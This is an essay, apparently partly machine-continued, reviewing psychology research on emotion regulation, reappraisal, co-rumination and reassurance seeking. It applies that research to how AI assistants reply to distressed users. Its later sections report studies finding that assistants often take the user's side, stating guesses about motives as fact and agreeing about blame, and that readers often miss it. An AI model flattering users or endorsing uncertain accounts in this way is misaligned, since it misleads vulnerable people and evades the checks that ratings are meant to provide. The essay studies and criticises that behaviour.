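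Very upset people often use different strategies in daily life than in the laboratory. Kozubal, Szuster and Wielgopolan (2023), in *Emotional regulation strategies in daily life*, asked 88 adults to write each evening for a week about whatever had upset them most that day. The stronger the emotion, the less likely they were to reappraise and the more likely they were to ruminate. Distraction was the least common of the five strategies in the diary, appearing in 28% of entries. *Emotion Regulation in Everyday Life* reports a similar study that tested five predictions from laboratory research and found support only for the link between intensity and reappraisal.

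Upset people do seem to give up on reappraisal. In the laboratory, offered a choice between reappraisal and distraction, they pick distraction, but at home they may well ruminate instead. An assistant could at least remind them that distraction is an option.

### Culture and gender

The evidence against suppression comes largely from Western countries, where people tend to value open expression. In *Suppression Benefits Boys in Taiwan* (2017), Yeh, Bedford and colleagues argue that suppression can have a social purpose in Chinese societies, which value harmony more. Hiding anger at a friend may save the friendship, and it gives a person time to work out an appropriate response.

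In a meta-analysis by Hu and colleagues, the correlation between suppression and signs of poor mental health was 0.19 in Western samples and 0.06 in Eastern ones. Suppression was associated with lower wellbeing, such as a worse quality of life, only in the Western samples. Culture made no difference to the results for reappraisal.

Yeh and colleagues studied two samples of Taiwanese adolescents, of 695 and 433 students. In both, boys who suppressed more also tended to reappraise more (correlations of about 0.3), while among girls the two habits were almost unrelated. The second sample also answered questions about conflict with their parents. Boys in that sample who suppressed their feelings had less resentment, self-blame and social withdrawal, and fewer psychosomatic symptoms, if they also reappraised a lot, but girls did not. The paper's title goes further than this result, which is that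 reappraisal offset some of the harms of suppression for boys.

These findings wouldn't justify an assistant giving different advice to users with Chinese names, or to men. Even the Western correlation is small, so a user's culture is a weak guide to how suppression will affect them. Their workplace may be a better guide, because colleagues in some offices would respect a user who said the decision hurt them, while colleagues in others would hold it against them for years.

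### Regulatory flexibility, and whether it pays

If no strategy is always best, the useful skill is choosing between them. Researchers call this regulatory flexibility, and Bonanno and Burton divide it into three abilities that a person uses in order:

- **Context sensitivity** is noticing what a situation demands or allows, and working out which strategy suits it. The user might see that the manager is rushing to a meeting and leave the subject until later.
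- **Repertoire** is the range of strategies a person can use. Someone who only knows how to plan will have trouble with a bereavement.
- **Responsiveness to feedback** is checking whether a strategy is working, then keeping it, stopping or trying another. The user might realise that an hour of planning has turned into rumination and go to bed.

A 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, summarised in Simply Psychology's *Emotion Regulation Flexibility And Momentary Affect*, gives this account some support. The researchers questioned 158 people in the United States and 144 in China four times a day for three weeks. In both countries, people were less distressed at moments when they showed more context sensitivity and used more of their repertoire. The results for feedback were less consistent, as dropping a strategy that wasn't working was linked to less depressed mood but not to less anxiety. Birk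 and Bonanno (2016) suggest that switching helps only if the new strategy suits the strength of the emotion.

Flexibility in showing emotion also looks useful. *Flexible Emotion Regulation* describes an experiment in which people had to exaggerate their expressions on some trials and hide them on others. Those who were better at both were less distressed at follow-up. A meta-analysis, *Emotional Expressive Flexibility and Mental Health*, found that being good at both was more consistently linked to mental health than being good at either one alone.

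However, an assistant needs to know which strategy suits which situation, and research has been less successful at establishing this. *The Wisdom to Know the Difference* (Haines, Gleeson and colleagues, 2016) tested the theory about control with 74 young adults. For a week, a phone app asked them about ten times a day how much they had reappraised and how much control they had had over events since the last survey. On average, a person's reappraisal neither rose nor fell as their control increased. But people who reappraised more at times when they had less control were less depressed, anxious and stressed, while the total amount of reappraisal was unrelated to these symptoms.

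Ford and Troy cited this result as support for the theory. Willroth, Young and colleagues (2025) then repeated the study in a preregistered replication with 285 US adults. In *Preregistered Direct Replication and Extension of “The Wisdom to Know the Difference”*, they report no evidence that this kind of matching is associated with wellbeing, even after controlling for likely confounders. The team included Troy, Mauss and Ford, who had done much to popularize the theory, so hostility to the idea can't explain the result.

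The theory about intensity was no better supported. *Strategy-situation fit as currently operationalized in daily life* combined twelve datasets covering 1,511 people, mostly psychology students, and more than 160,000 moments. Choosing distraction when feelings were strong and reappraisal when they were mild was not significantly associated with better mood or less depression.

A few results are positive. At a 2021 conference, Leslie-Miller, Joormann and Quinn presented *The Adaptive Role of Coping Flexibility*, a week-long diary study in which the match between emotion-focused coping and control did predict depressed mood. *Strategy‐Situation Fit of Proactive Emotion Regulation and the Role of Personality* reports that people had better overall wellbeing if they chose their situations more actively when they already felt good. That effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and it is of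 little use to someone who feels terrible. More flexibility may not always be better. In *Emotion regulation variability and flexibility in daily life*, people who adjusted their strategies very little or a great deal had slightly worse moods than those in between.

Crude measurement may partly explain the negative results. Haines and colleagues asked people how much control they had over everything since the last survey, not whether they could still change what was bothering them. Matching the strategy to the situation might also matter mainly for a few big events a year, which a week of surveys would usually miss. And a person's average mood is weak evidence of whether a plan would have solved one particular problem. Still, anyone who builds an assistant around "plan if controllable, distract if intense" is relying on plausible guesses.

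### The same message in four situations

The guesses are still useful because the assistant has to say something. The examples below apply them to the same user message with one fact changed.

**The user can appeal.** Perhaps the manager has invited comments until Friday. The planner's reply is now the best of the six, because a good plan might get the project back. At half past midnight, the plan can be just two sentences in a notes app. The reframer's reply could do harm, because a user who decides that the change was only about workload may feel well enough to miss the deadline. Reappraisal could still help if it is about the meeting. "Asking how a decision was made is a normal thing to do" might help a nervous user talk to the manager without making them care less about the project.

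**The decision is final.** The user has already appealed and lost. Rehearsing another speech to the manager would be close to rumination, so reframing and acceptance would help more. Accepting the situation is now reasonable, though it would have been a mistake before Friday.

The assistant should find out what the user is feeling now, though. Shu and colleagues (2021) had people write online about something that made them anxious or sad, and other people replied. Advice worked better for anxiety, and emotional support worked better for sadness. A user who is mourning the project may want comfort or a new way of seeing it. A user who is afraid of losing their job next can still do something about it.

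**The manager was abusive.** Suppose the manager has shouted at the user for months and mocked the user's work in front of the team while announcing the change. The reframer's suggestion that projects "often change hands because of workload or timing" is now the worst of the six replies, because it explains away mistreatment and could weaken the anger that might push the user to leave. The planner's advice to ask the manager for twenty minutes could also go badly. A better plan would be to write down what happened, with dates, and take it to a union, HR or someone else the manager doesn't control. The connector's reply is useful too, since a friend may have noticed things the user has come to see as normal.

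The assistant has heard only one side, but it can say that mocking someone in front of colleagues is wrong without judging the rest of the story.

**The user is too upset to think.** The reframer's question, "What other explanations can you think of?", requires thinking that this user can't do, and so does the planner's draft. A better reply is short, with one sentence of validation and then a suggestion of something absorbing and easy, such as a familiar comedy. The assistant can offer to come back to the problem with the manager in the morning. If anything in the message hints at self-harm, the assistant should ask about that directly before suggesting anything.

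The last situation can overlap with any of the others. A user who is extremely upset on Wednesday night and has until Friday to appeal a decision needs distraction that night and a plan on Thursday. An assistant that offers only one of these will fail to meet the other need.

### What the assistant can read and what it must ask

The original message includes the event, the feeling and a sign of rumination, but leaves out most of the facts that distinguish these four situations.

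| Fact | What the text may show | A question that would help |
|---|---|---|
| How upset the user is | Broken sentences, repetition, extreme words; but some people write calmly in a terrible state | "Can you think about this right now, or is it too much?" |
| Whether the decision is final | Usually nothing, unless the user mentions an appeal or a deadline | "Has anyone told you it's final?" |
| How the manager behaves | Insults or threats, if the user reports them; people who are used to them may not | "What is your manager usually like with you?" |
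| What the workplace tolerates | The user's job or country, which is weak evidence | "What would happen if you told people there that you were upset?" |
| Whether the last reply helped | Thanks, silence, or the same complaint again | "Did that help, or should we try something else?" |

The assistant should ask one question at a time and skip any that wouldn't change its reply, because an upset user may not want to answer a long list late at night. It should first find out how upset the user is, since someone too upset to think can't use a plan or a new interpretation. If the user can think, the assistant should then ask whether the decision that upset them is final. A humiliated person may say yes because they can't face asking, so if nobody has told them it's final, the plan can start with finding out.

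## How people regulate one another's emotions

Unlike most people in the studies above, users who write to an assistant about their feelings are sharing them with someone else, as people usually do. Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, cite research in which people shared 80 to 95% of their emotional experiences with somebody, usually soon afterward and more than once. Psychologists call this interpersonal emotion regulation, which means influencing one's own feelings through another person, or influencing another person's feelings.

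People are poor judges of which help works. Comfort brings them closer to whoever gives it, but practical help or a new way of seeing the event seems to reduce their distress more. Some help keeps a problem going, though it often feels kind at the time.

### Whose feelings, and whose response

*Interpersonal Emotion Regulation* (Zaki and Williams, 2013) sorts the ways people regulate one another's emotions by whose feelings someone is trying to change and whether the benefit depends on how the other person responds. For example, a user who phones their sister about a lost project may be trying to change their own feelings. The call might help only if she responds sympathetically, or it might help because talking about the loss is a relief whatever she says.

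| | Depends on the other person's response | Doesn't depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| The user regulates their own feelings | The user feels better because the sister is kind about it | The user feels better because describing the day made it clearer, though the sister was barely listening |
| The sister regulates the user's feelings | The sister is pleased because she can hear the user calming down | The sister is pleased that she picked up the phone, whether or not it helped |

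If describing a bad day helps by itself, a user who types it out to an assistant might have got the same relief from writing in a notebook. In a study that compares using an assistant with doing nothing, that relief would look like an effect of the assistant.

People also vary in how much they tend to turn to others to regulate their emotions and in how helpful they find it. Williams, Morelli and colleagues (2018), in *Interpersonal Emotion Regulation*, a later paper with the same main title, treat these as separate traits. A user who writes to an assistant every day may therefore not find that it helps.

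### Comfort and a new perspective

Bernard Rimé, a Belgian psychologist, argues that a bad experience creates two needs. The person needs comfort because they are distressed, and they need to change how they interpret the event, because that interpretation will keep setting off the same feeling until it changes. Comfort doesn't change the interpretation, so Rimé expects the relief to wear off within hours.

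Nils and Rimé tested this with 89 young adults, each of whom came to the laboratory with a psychology student they knew well, usually a close friend. The young adults watched nine and a half minutes of television footage about child prostitution, cruelty at livestock markets and Nazi concentration camps. Meanwhile, the student, who didn't see the footage, read instructions on how to behave in the five- to ten-minute conversation that followed.

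Half of the students had to be warm and sympathetic, and the other half had to stay emotionally neutral. Some students in each half also had to offer a positive perspective by saying that the footage had contributed to tougher laws, the closure of the markets and the Nuremberg trials, and that people are also capable of great good. The rest gave no opinion. Two days later, the young adults came back and watched the film again.

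| Listener | Upset after talking (1–10) | Upset two days later (1–10) | Closeness after talking (1–7) | Benefit of the talk, rated two days later (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, no reframing | 7.55 | 7.15 | 6.50 | 4.47 |
| Warm, with reframing | 6.50 | 6.09 | 6.43 | 4.62 |
| Neutral, with reframing | 5.82 | 5.30 | 6.05 | 4.23 |
| Neutral, no reframing | 6.65 | 7.02 | 5.86 | 3.70 |

Reframing lowered distress by about 0.9 points right after the conversation and by 1.4 points two days later. Warmth raised distress by about 0.8 points at first and made no difference after two days. It made people feel closer to the listener and less lonely, but only on the first day.

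People with warm listeners rated the conversation as somewhat more helpful, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Reframing had no significant effect on these ratings, even though it was the only thing that had reduced distress. If the makers of an assistant had run this experiment and looked only at user ratings, they would probably have chosen warmth and might have left out reframing.

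They wouldn't have had to choose, because warmth and reframing together did well on every measure. People who got both were less upset than those who got only warmth, felt just as close to their listener, and rated the conversation highest of the four groups.

People in the experiment who talked to a warm listener did worse than those who talked to a neutral one. Everyone talked to somebody, so this isn't evidence that talking to a sympathetic friend is worse than not talking. Nils and Rimé describe two earlier experiments in which people who talked about an upsetting film coped better with a second viewing than people who hadn't talked. In a third, talking to a listener who questioned their view of the film helped people more than not talking, but talking to a supportive listener didn't. Warmth alone probably adds little to recovery, but there is no good evidence that it does lasting harm.

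The experiment also made reframing easy. The markets had closed, so the listeners had real news to offer. An assistant has no news like that about the user's manager. If it says "Projects often change hands because of workload," it is guessing, and the user may know the guess is wrong.

*An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* (Batenburg and Das, 2014) comes closer to writing to a chatbot. Its 115 participants, mostly Dutch students, wrote for 15 minutes about the most stressful thing in their lives. Half wrote about their deepest emotions, and half about what the event had taught them and how they had coped. Some then read a short reply on the screen, supposedly from another participant. The researchers had written the replies in advance and did not adapt them to each story.

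The comforting reply called the story impressive and said its writer had been through something similar. The reframing reply praised how the person had dealt with the situation and said they would know better what to do next time. Among people who had just expressed their emotions, the reframing reply reduced distress, while the comforting reply helped no more than getting no reply, though people liked it. Batenburg and Das had expected comfort to work best for this group. Neither reply affected people who had already written about what they had learned.

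Flattery may explain part of this effect, since the reframing reply began with a compliment and the comforting one didn't praise anything the person had done. But it is striking that five stock sentences could help at all. They gave emotional writers something the other writers had already worked out for themselves, which fits Rimé's theory well.

### Letting off steam

*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Activities that calm the body, such as slow breathing, meditation and muscle relaxation, reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations. Activities that increase arousal, such as hitting a bag or going for a run, had no average effect (0.02). This is the best-known recent evidence against the common belief that an emotion fades once people let it out,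 though it is only about anger.

Kjærvik and Bushman studied physical activity, so their finding doesn't prove that complaining to a friend is useless, as news reports often claim. Thomas Denson's experiment is more relevant to complaining in words, because people in it stayed angry if they wrote about why someone had wronged them.

The calming result is also less certain for people who are already angry. In most of these studies, nobody had provoked the participants beforehand. In the studies where participants had been provoked, calming activities reduced anger by only 0.22, which wasn't statistically significant. An assistant can reasonably suggest a few minutes of slow breathing before an angry user writes to their manager, but it shouldn't promise that this will help much.

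### When a new perspective feels like a brush-off

Reframing works less reliably outside these experiments. In *Helping to Feel Better or Do Better?*, Pauw, Kirin and Righetti (2026) first asked 993 people in relationships what they would find helpful from a partner when upset. Acceptance, reframing and problem solving had the highest scores, which were almost identical.

The researchers then followed 494 other people for a month. Each had chosen a personal goal that was causing them bad feelings, most often about health. At the end, people whose partners had done more problem solving felt better about the goal and had made more progress. People whose partners had done more reframing, or had kept going over the problem with them, improved less. Acceptance made no significant difference.

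Pauw and colleagues suggest that reframing can feel invalidating, as if the partner thinks the feeling is a mistake, but there are other explanations. Partners may try harder to cheer someone up when things are going badly, in which case the bad month caused the reframing. The participants also had to choose goals they could make progress on within the month, so their problems were controllable. Reframing a controllable problem, such as an unpaid bill, leaves it unsolved, and Troy and her colleagues expected reappraisal to help least with problems of this sort.

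Strangers can reframe each other's problems without giving offence. For *How to Improve Others' Emotions*, Jurkiewicz, McGarrigle and Oveis (2023) paired 242 students who didn't know each other for a six-minute video call about something stressful in one student's life. The more the listener said they had reframed the problem, the better the speaker felt, with correlations of a little over 0.2. Listeners who reported more reframing also seemed more responsive, meaning caring and understanding. The listener's acceptance of the speaker's emotions had no direct link with how the speaker felt, but it was also correlated with seeming responsive, and seeming responsive was strongly correlated with the speaker feeling better. These are all correlations, and some students may have had problems that were easier to see in a good light.

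Small differences in wording seem to matter. One listener who scored high on acceptance called the other student's worry "definitely a stress I think many college students are dealing with". Another, who scored high on discouraging emotion, replied to a student's uncertainty with "that's pretty much all of college students". Both said the problem was common, but the first took it seriously while the second discouraged further discussion. An assistant that answers in text can't use tone of voice to show which it means.

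This is the main argument for validating a feeling before trying to change it. The case is indirect, because none of these experiments varied the order. Nils and Rimé think people are seldom ready to change their view of an event soon after it happens, and they recommend comfort first and reframing later. In their own experiment, all the reframing listeners, including the neutral ones, had instructions to say that the person's reaction was completely normal and legitimate. Nils and Rimé don't discuss this detail, but it hints at the same conclusion, since even the neutral reframing that worked included some validation.

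Validation may suit some feelings better than others. *The who and what of validation*, an experimental study, suggests that validating shame or sadness before challenging the thoughts behind it might work well for people who have trouble regulating their emotions. Validation seemed less likely to help with fear and anxiety, for which the paper recommends challenging the thought or having the person face what they fear. According to the paper, researchers still need to test this directly in treatment.

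For the user, who is humiliated, a sentence of validation has almost no downside and may make the rest of the reply easier to accept. The assistant can offer it without taking the user's side against the manager, though AI replies often do both. Nobody has established how long to wait before offering another perspective, and the right time might be one sentence later or the next morning.

### Help that keeps the problem going

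Some help works immediately but leaves the person worse off later. *Integrating Empathy and Interpersonal Emotion Regulation* (Zaki, 2019) describes parents who see a baby's crying at night as an emergency and rush to soothe it. Their children later find it harder to soothe themselves and continue to sleep badly. Similarly, children with chronic pain tend to be more depressed and anxious if their parents see the pain as a catastrophe and often keep them home from school. Children who are harder to soothe or in more pain also alarm their parents more, so the children's distress probably causes some of the parents' behavior.

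According to Zaki, these parents can't bear the child's distress, so they do whatever ends it fastest. An assistant doesn't share the parents' motive, but it could learn the same habit if its developers reward it for how users feel at the end of a conversation.

Friends co-ruminate when they repeatedly dwell together on one person's problems and bad feelings. Amanda Rose introduced the term in *Co-Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys* (2002), a questionnaire study of schoolchildren. Children who co-ruminated more had closer friendships and also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. In a 2007 study, Rose and two colleagues followed children and adolescents for six months. Co-rumination predicted increased closeness in both girls and boys, but increased symptoms only in girls. Girls with more symptoms also went on to co-ruminate more.

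These studies can't prove that the talking caused the symptoms, but they explain why people keep doing it. Each conversation makes the friendship feel stronger, and people can easily blame their worsening mood on the problem they are discussing. Co-rumination is also hard to tell from good listening while it is happening. Someone who asks a friend what their manager said, how it felt and what else the manager has done is being attentive. If the two have the same conversation twice more that week and neither suggests doing anything, it has become co-rumination.

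**Reassurance seeking.** Most reassurance is harmless. If the user asks once whether it is normal to request a meeting with a manager, a plain "yes" tells them something they can use. The trouble starts when someone asks the same question repeatedly and no answer lasts. The cycle goes like this:

1. A doubt appears and feels unbearable. The user thinks, "Maybe they took the project away because I'm no good."
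2. The user asks someone, who says that of course they are good at their job.
3. The doubt goes away, and the relief teaches the user that asking is how to get rid of it.
4. The doubt returns, often in a new form. The friend might have been saying it to be nice, or the user might have left out the mistake they made in March.
5. The user asks again, usually sooner than the last time.

A friend's answer never settles the doubt because the user wants certainty, which no friend can provide. Asking also prevents the user from finding out that they could have got on with the evening despite the doubt.

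In 1976, the psychologist James Coyne described how seeking reassurance can strain a depressed person's relationships. Friends and relatives offer reassurance but become tired and irritated. The person notices the irritation, takes it as evidence that nobody really cares, and asks again. Thomas Joiner and other psychologists later studied this habit as "excessive reassurance seeking".

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have frightening, unwanted thoughts and perform rituals to relieve the fear. Someone afraid of contamination may wash their hands forty times a day. Asking a husband "Are you sure I won't get ill?" can serve the same purpose as washing, with the husband performing part of the ritual. In the standard psychological treatment, exposure and response prevention, patients face what they fear without the ritual. Zaki mentions a therapist who tells a patient to touch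 a toilet seat. If the therapist then promised that the seat was clean, the patient would learn only that toilet seats are safe when a therapist says so.

For the same reason, therapists often ask families to cut down on reassurance, ideally gradually and with the patient's agreement. A relative can still be kind, and might say that they can see how frightened the person is and that this is one of the questions they had agreed not to answer.

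Zaki cites research showing that even among therapists who use exposure therapy, many soften it by choosing milder tasks, stopping early or adding relaxation exercises. Little evidence suggests that this helps, and some suggests that it makes treatment less effective. Therapists with more empathy were more likely to do it. An assistant trained to be as comforting as possible might make the same error, and researchers have begun to run experiments on AI reassurance.

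Most people who ask an assistant for reassurance don't have OCD, and it would be cruel to refuse someone who asks once. Repeated requests are the warning sign. When a user asks for the fourth time whether they are good at their job, the assistant could point out that the reassurance from its earlier answers hasn't lasted, and ask what they would do this evening if they had to leave the question unanswered.

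### Help that leaves people more capable

Other help makes people better at regulating their emotions the next time. Zaki contrasts parents who punish, dismiss or belittle a child's bad feelings with parents who acknowledge the feelings, talk about them and work with the child to find another way of seeing the situation. Both kinds of parent want the bad feeling to stop, but children whose parents talk it through become better at regulating their own emotions, while children whose feelings are punished or dismissed tend to have more trouble with emotions and behaviour later. Talking it through is a form of scaffolding, because the child does part of the regulating at first and all of it later.

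Psychologists call this kind of help autonomy support. The helper takes the person's view seriously, offers choices and leaves the decision to them. The planner could do this by asking the user what they want from a meeting before drafting anything.

But respecting people's wishes can conflict with building their abilities. Zaki describes an experiment in which volunteers could give hints to a distressed person who was struggling with anagrams and had asked for help. Some volunteers learned that too many hints would harm the person's later performance. Of these, the volunteers the researchers had led to feel empathy gave fewer hints, against the person's wishes, while those in a neutral state gave about as many as before.

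Holding back was probably the more caring choice, but the volunteers knew there would be another test. A user who asks an assistant to write the whole speech to the manager may never need to make such a speech again. The assistant can offer to write it or to work on it together, and let the user choose this time.

Help can also work better when the recipient hardly notices it. Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000), in *Invisible Support and Adjustment to Stress*, studied couples in which one partner was preparing for the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Both partners kept daily diaries. The candidates' mood held up best when their partner reported giving support but they didn't report receiving any. Support they noticed helped less or was associated with a worse mood.

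The usual explanation is that visible help, such as saying "You look stressed, let me help," reminds the candidate of the exam and implies that they aren't coping, whereas quietly cooking dinner doesn't. But people may also be more likely to notice and remember help on bad days, and diary studies can't completely rule that out.

Helping others regulate their emotions may also benefit the helper. *Helping Others Regulate Emotion Predicts Increased Regulation of One's Own Emotions* (Doré et al., 2017) analysed three weeks of activity on an anonymous website where members wrote about their problems and replied to each other's posts. Members who spent more of their time helping, relative to posting about their own problems, had a larger drop in depression. Greater use of reappraisal (finding another way to see a situation) in their own lives statistically accounted for this. Reappraising a stranger's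 problems may be good practice, partly because it is easier than reappraising one's own.

These members chose how much to help, though, so those who were already recovering may have helped more because they had more energy for other people. The finding is still promising for the connector role. An assistant could encourage the user to check on a colleague who is also having a hard time, as well as to ask a friend for support.

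### What a human helper has and an assistant lacks

Co-regulation means that two people steady each other's emotional state over time, which is narrower than one person helping another. An assistant probably can't take part in it, for reasons that also affect how far the findings above apply to AI.

A sister who listens to the user will eventually have a bad week and need the user to listen to her. An assistant never needs support in return. That can be a relief to someone who feels like a burden, but it removes the chance to help, and with it the practice that members of Doré's website may have benefited from. Co-rumination might also be worse with an assistant than with a friend, because the user could become depressed without gaining a friendship. A girl who goes over her problems with a friend at least ends up closer to that friend, who may bring food when something goes really wrong.

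Friends and family have limited time and patience for giving reassurance. If a user's sister is asleep at half past midnight, the user has to wait, and may find by morning that the feeling has eased. Friends also get bored of hearing the same story, and a good one eventually asks, "So what are you going to do?" These limits can hurt, particularly when weary friends start to avoid a depressed person. An assistant would spare the user that rejection, but it would also answer the same question twenty times in a night. The cycle of seeking reassurance could therefore repeat faster with an assistant, even if it did less damage to the user's relationships.

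Partners and close friends know things that an upset person leaves out. Zaki cites research in which people deliberately made their partners more worried about a problem the partners were taking too lightly. A user's sister might remember that the user felt just as humiliated about their last job and was glad a month later to have left. An assistant mostly has only what the user has typed, even if it keeps notes from earlier conversations.

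Partners can also give practical help. The problem solving that helped people with their goals in Pauw and colleagues' study could have included looking after the children during a gym class, whereas an assistant would mostly give advice. Invisible support transfers even less well, because users normally have to ask an assistant for help and so will almost always notice it. It would be manipulative for an assistant to hide what it was trying to do. A better substitute is a question that lets users arrive at their own answer. The mere presence of someone close also reduces people's reactions to stress and pain, according to research that Zaki cites, and text on a screen has no obvious way to do this.

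The findings on reframing are the most likely to transfer to an AI assistant, since reframing depends more on what the helper says than on who says it. Batenburg and Das found that it worked when participants received prewritten replies from a fictitious stranger. But the participants thought a person had read their story, and the comforting reply included a claim to have lived through something similar, which an assistant can't honestly make.

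## What assistants say to distressed users

Batenburg and Das wrote their stock replies in advance, so they knew what kind of help each participant received. An assistant writes a new reply every time, so researchers have to collect and sort a large number of replies to learn what kind of help it tends to give.

Researchers who have studied assistants' replies to distressed users find that assistants comfort almost everyone and usually offer another way of seeing the event. They ask a question in only about a third of replies. In a sizeable minority, they agree with the user's account of who did what and why, and people who read those replies often don't notice.

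### Nine things a reply can do

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, took 2,991 posts from four Reddit forums, two for venting and two for asking advice. They left out posts containing words such as "venting" or "advice", so that only the content would show what the writer wanted. They then had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, reply to each post three times, once with no special instructions, once with the instruction that it was a close friend of the writer, and once with the instruction that it was the writer's therapist.

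The team worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine behaviours to look for. The examples below apply their definitions to the user who lost a project.

| Group | Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | Validating the feeling | "It makes sense that you feel humiliated." |
| Soothing | Calming the person down | "You can leave all of this until the morning." |
| Soothing | Affirming the person's worth | "You built that project, and that took skill." |
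| Reframing | Offering another interpretation | "Your manager may have been short of staff." |
| Reframing | Explaining some psychology | "Most people replay a humiliation, especially at night." |
| Reframing | Disputing the user's view of who is to blame | "This wasn't your fault," if the user blames themselves |
| Endorsing | Stating a guess about motives or the future as fact | "Your manager obviously doesn't value you." |
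| Endorsing | Agreeing with the user's view of who is to blame | "That was unfair of your manager," if the user thinks so |
| Endorsing | Raising the emotional intensity | "What a betrayal. I'm furious for you." |

Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, coded the replies. For each behaviour, they first decided whether it was present and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 4. The three groups came from a factor analysis, which identifies behaviours that tend to occur together.

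The first example is validation and the seventh is endorsement. They are easy to confuse because both sound kind. But soothing and endorsing were almost unrelated in these replies (the correlation was 0.04), so an assistant can stop taking sides without becoming colder.

The coding has some quirks. Raising the emotional intensity isn't really agreement, though the two tended to occur in the same replies. The soother's line "you did nothing wrong" counts as endorsing if the user thinks the manager wronged them, but as reframing if the user blames themselves, because it then disputes their view. That seems right to me as a description of what the words do, but it means coders have to read the user's message before they can code the reply.

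### How often GPT-5.6 takes the user's side

Each soothing behaviour appeared in 80 to 93% of replies and each reframing behaviour in 68 to 85%. Most replies therefore did some of both, the combination that worked best in Nils and Rimé's experiment with the upsetting film. Each endorsing behaviour appeared in 19 to 40% of replies.

The judges had instructions to describe what a reply did, whether or not it was the right thing to say, so these last figures are not error rates. If the manager mocked the user in front of the team, an assistant should endorse the user's view that this was wrong. Chi and colleagues make the same point. They see the problem as poor calibration, where an assistant treats an uncertain interpretation as settled.

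Assistants did more soothing (by 0.58 standard deviations) and more endorsing (by 0.31) when people vented than when they asked for advice. Part of the reason may be that people make more sweeping claims when they vent, which gives an assistant more to agree with. In a larger collection of posts by 14,040 people who had used both kinds of forum, the same people used far more all-or-nothing language when venting and more tentative language when asking for advice. A difference of 0.23 in endorsing remained after the researchers adjusted for the posts' length, negativity, topic and amount of conflict.

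The user who writes at half past midnight and asks for nothing is venting. Assistants are most likely to agree with this kind of message, and at that hour the user is poorly placed to question that agreement.

Compared with replies written without instructions, the friend and therapist personas both increased soothing, by 0.35 and 0.48 standard deviations respectively. The friend persona also raised endorsing by 0.21 and lowered reframing by 0.08, while the therapist persona raised reframing by 0.22 and lowered endorsing by 0.10. The gap in endorsing between the two personas was wider for venting posts than for requests for advice.

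These effects are small, but they came from just two short sentences of instructions, and people who want emotional support often ask a chatbot to act as a friend or a therapist. Friend replies stated a guess as fact more often than therapist replies did, by 13 percentage points, and agreed about blame more often, by 7 points. They were no more likely to raise the emotional intensity, so someone checking for inflammatory language would have missed the difference.

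The therapist persona soothed more than the friend persona, but the difference disappeared once Chi and colleagues adjusted for reply length, so the therapist persona may have soothed more only because it wrote more. The gap in endorsing grew from about 0.3 to 0.43 after the same adjustment.

In an earlier round with GPT-5.3 and differently worded personas, the friend persona also increased endorsing and the therapist persona also reduced it, both by larger amounts. Because both the model and the wording changed between rounds, the difference doesn't show that newer models are less easily swayed. The researchers think the old wording had exaggerated some of the friend persona's effects.

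The study's main strength is that it uses real posts, though people wrote them for other Reddit users and might write differently to an assistant. It covers only the first reply, so it doesn't test whether a friend persona that agrees a little too readily would correct itself when the user adds details or agree more with each message, as friends do when they co-ruminate. The posters never saw the replies, so experiments are needed to measure how such replies affect a distressed person.

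### What readers miss

To check the two model judges, Chi and colleagues had two clinically trained people from a university counselling programme code 60 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. Even trained people often disagree about whether a reply has taken the user's side. Each model judge agreed fairly well with the average of the two experts, at about 0.64 for endorsing.

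Next, 94 US adults without such training each read one post and its three replies, and answered simplified versions of the same questions. About three people rated each reply. By majority vote, they found 18 of the 30 instances of endorsing that both experts had marked (60%), compared with 86% for soothing. They seldom saw endorsing where both experts had seen none, so their errors were mostly in overlooking it.

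With only 30 instances, the true figure could be anywhere from 42 to 75%. The experts' own disagreements probably don't excuse the lay raters, because both experts agreed on these 30 instances, which were presumably the clearer cases. The raters also had questions that described what to look for, which a distressed user would not have.

The raters found the three versions about equally helpful, with average scores out of 4 of 2.73 for replies without a persona, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. They weren't simply inattentive, since they could tell the personas apart better than chance, mainly by recognising the therapist. People might judge replies to their own problems differently from replies to a stranger's. Still, the result matters for training, because a company that relied on ratings like these to choose between the personas would have no reason to prefer the one that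 endorses less.

### Plenty of answers and few questions

In *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026) compared how GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro replied to 54 invented messages about everyday troubles, ranging from raw venting to practical requests. Each model received every message without further instructions. Two clinically trained coders, who didn't know which model had written each reply, sorted the contents of the 162 replies into categories.

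| What the reply did | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Acknowledged or validated the user's experience | 89.5% |
| Suggested a way to handle the emotion | 84.6% |
| Explained the emotion or what it meant | 67.3% |
| Gave practical help with the situation | 49.4% |
| Asked a question or invited the user to reflect | 35.2% |
| Named an emotion the user hadn't mentioned | 32.1% |
| Assessed risk or gave crisis resources | 3.1% |

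The low figure for risk is not alarming, because the researchers had excluded messages about suicide, self-harm and psychosis. The figure for questions is more concerning. Therapists usually help people work out what they feel and why, but these replies mostly supplied the answers. Notsu and colleagues describe this as providing emotional meaning when the models could have scaffolded it.

An assistant might tell a user, "It sounds as though you feel betrayed." That may be the word the user was looking for, and putting a feeling into words can make it less intense. But the word could also be wrong. A user who is mainly worried about their next performance review might accept "betrayed" because it sounds perceptive, and go to bed angrier with their manager than before. Asking "What hurts most about it?" would avoid that risk, but a tired user would have to work out the answer.

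A model that validates, explains and advises without asking a question has to guess at whatever the message leaves out, such as whether the manager's decision is final. Some of the invented messages were practical requests that may not have needed a question, but that can hardly explain why two thirds of the replies didn't ask one.

The models differed most in how often they asked questions or invited reflection. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about two thirds of its replies, GPT-5.5 in between 30 and 40%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in fewer than one in ten. The models were equally free to ask questions, so the difference probably comes from how each company trains its model. Gemini often named emotions that the user hadn't mentioned, while the other two did so in about a fifth of their replies.

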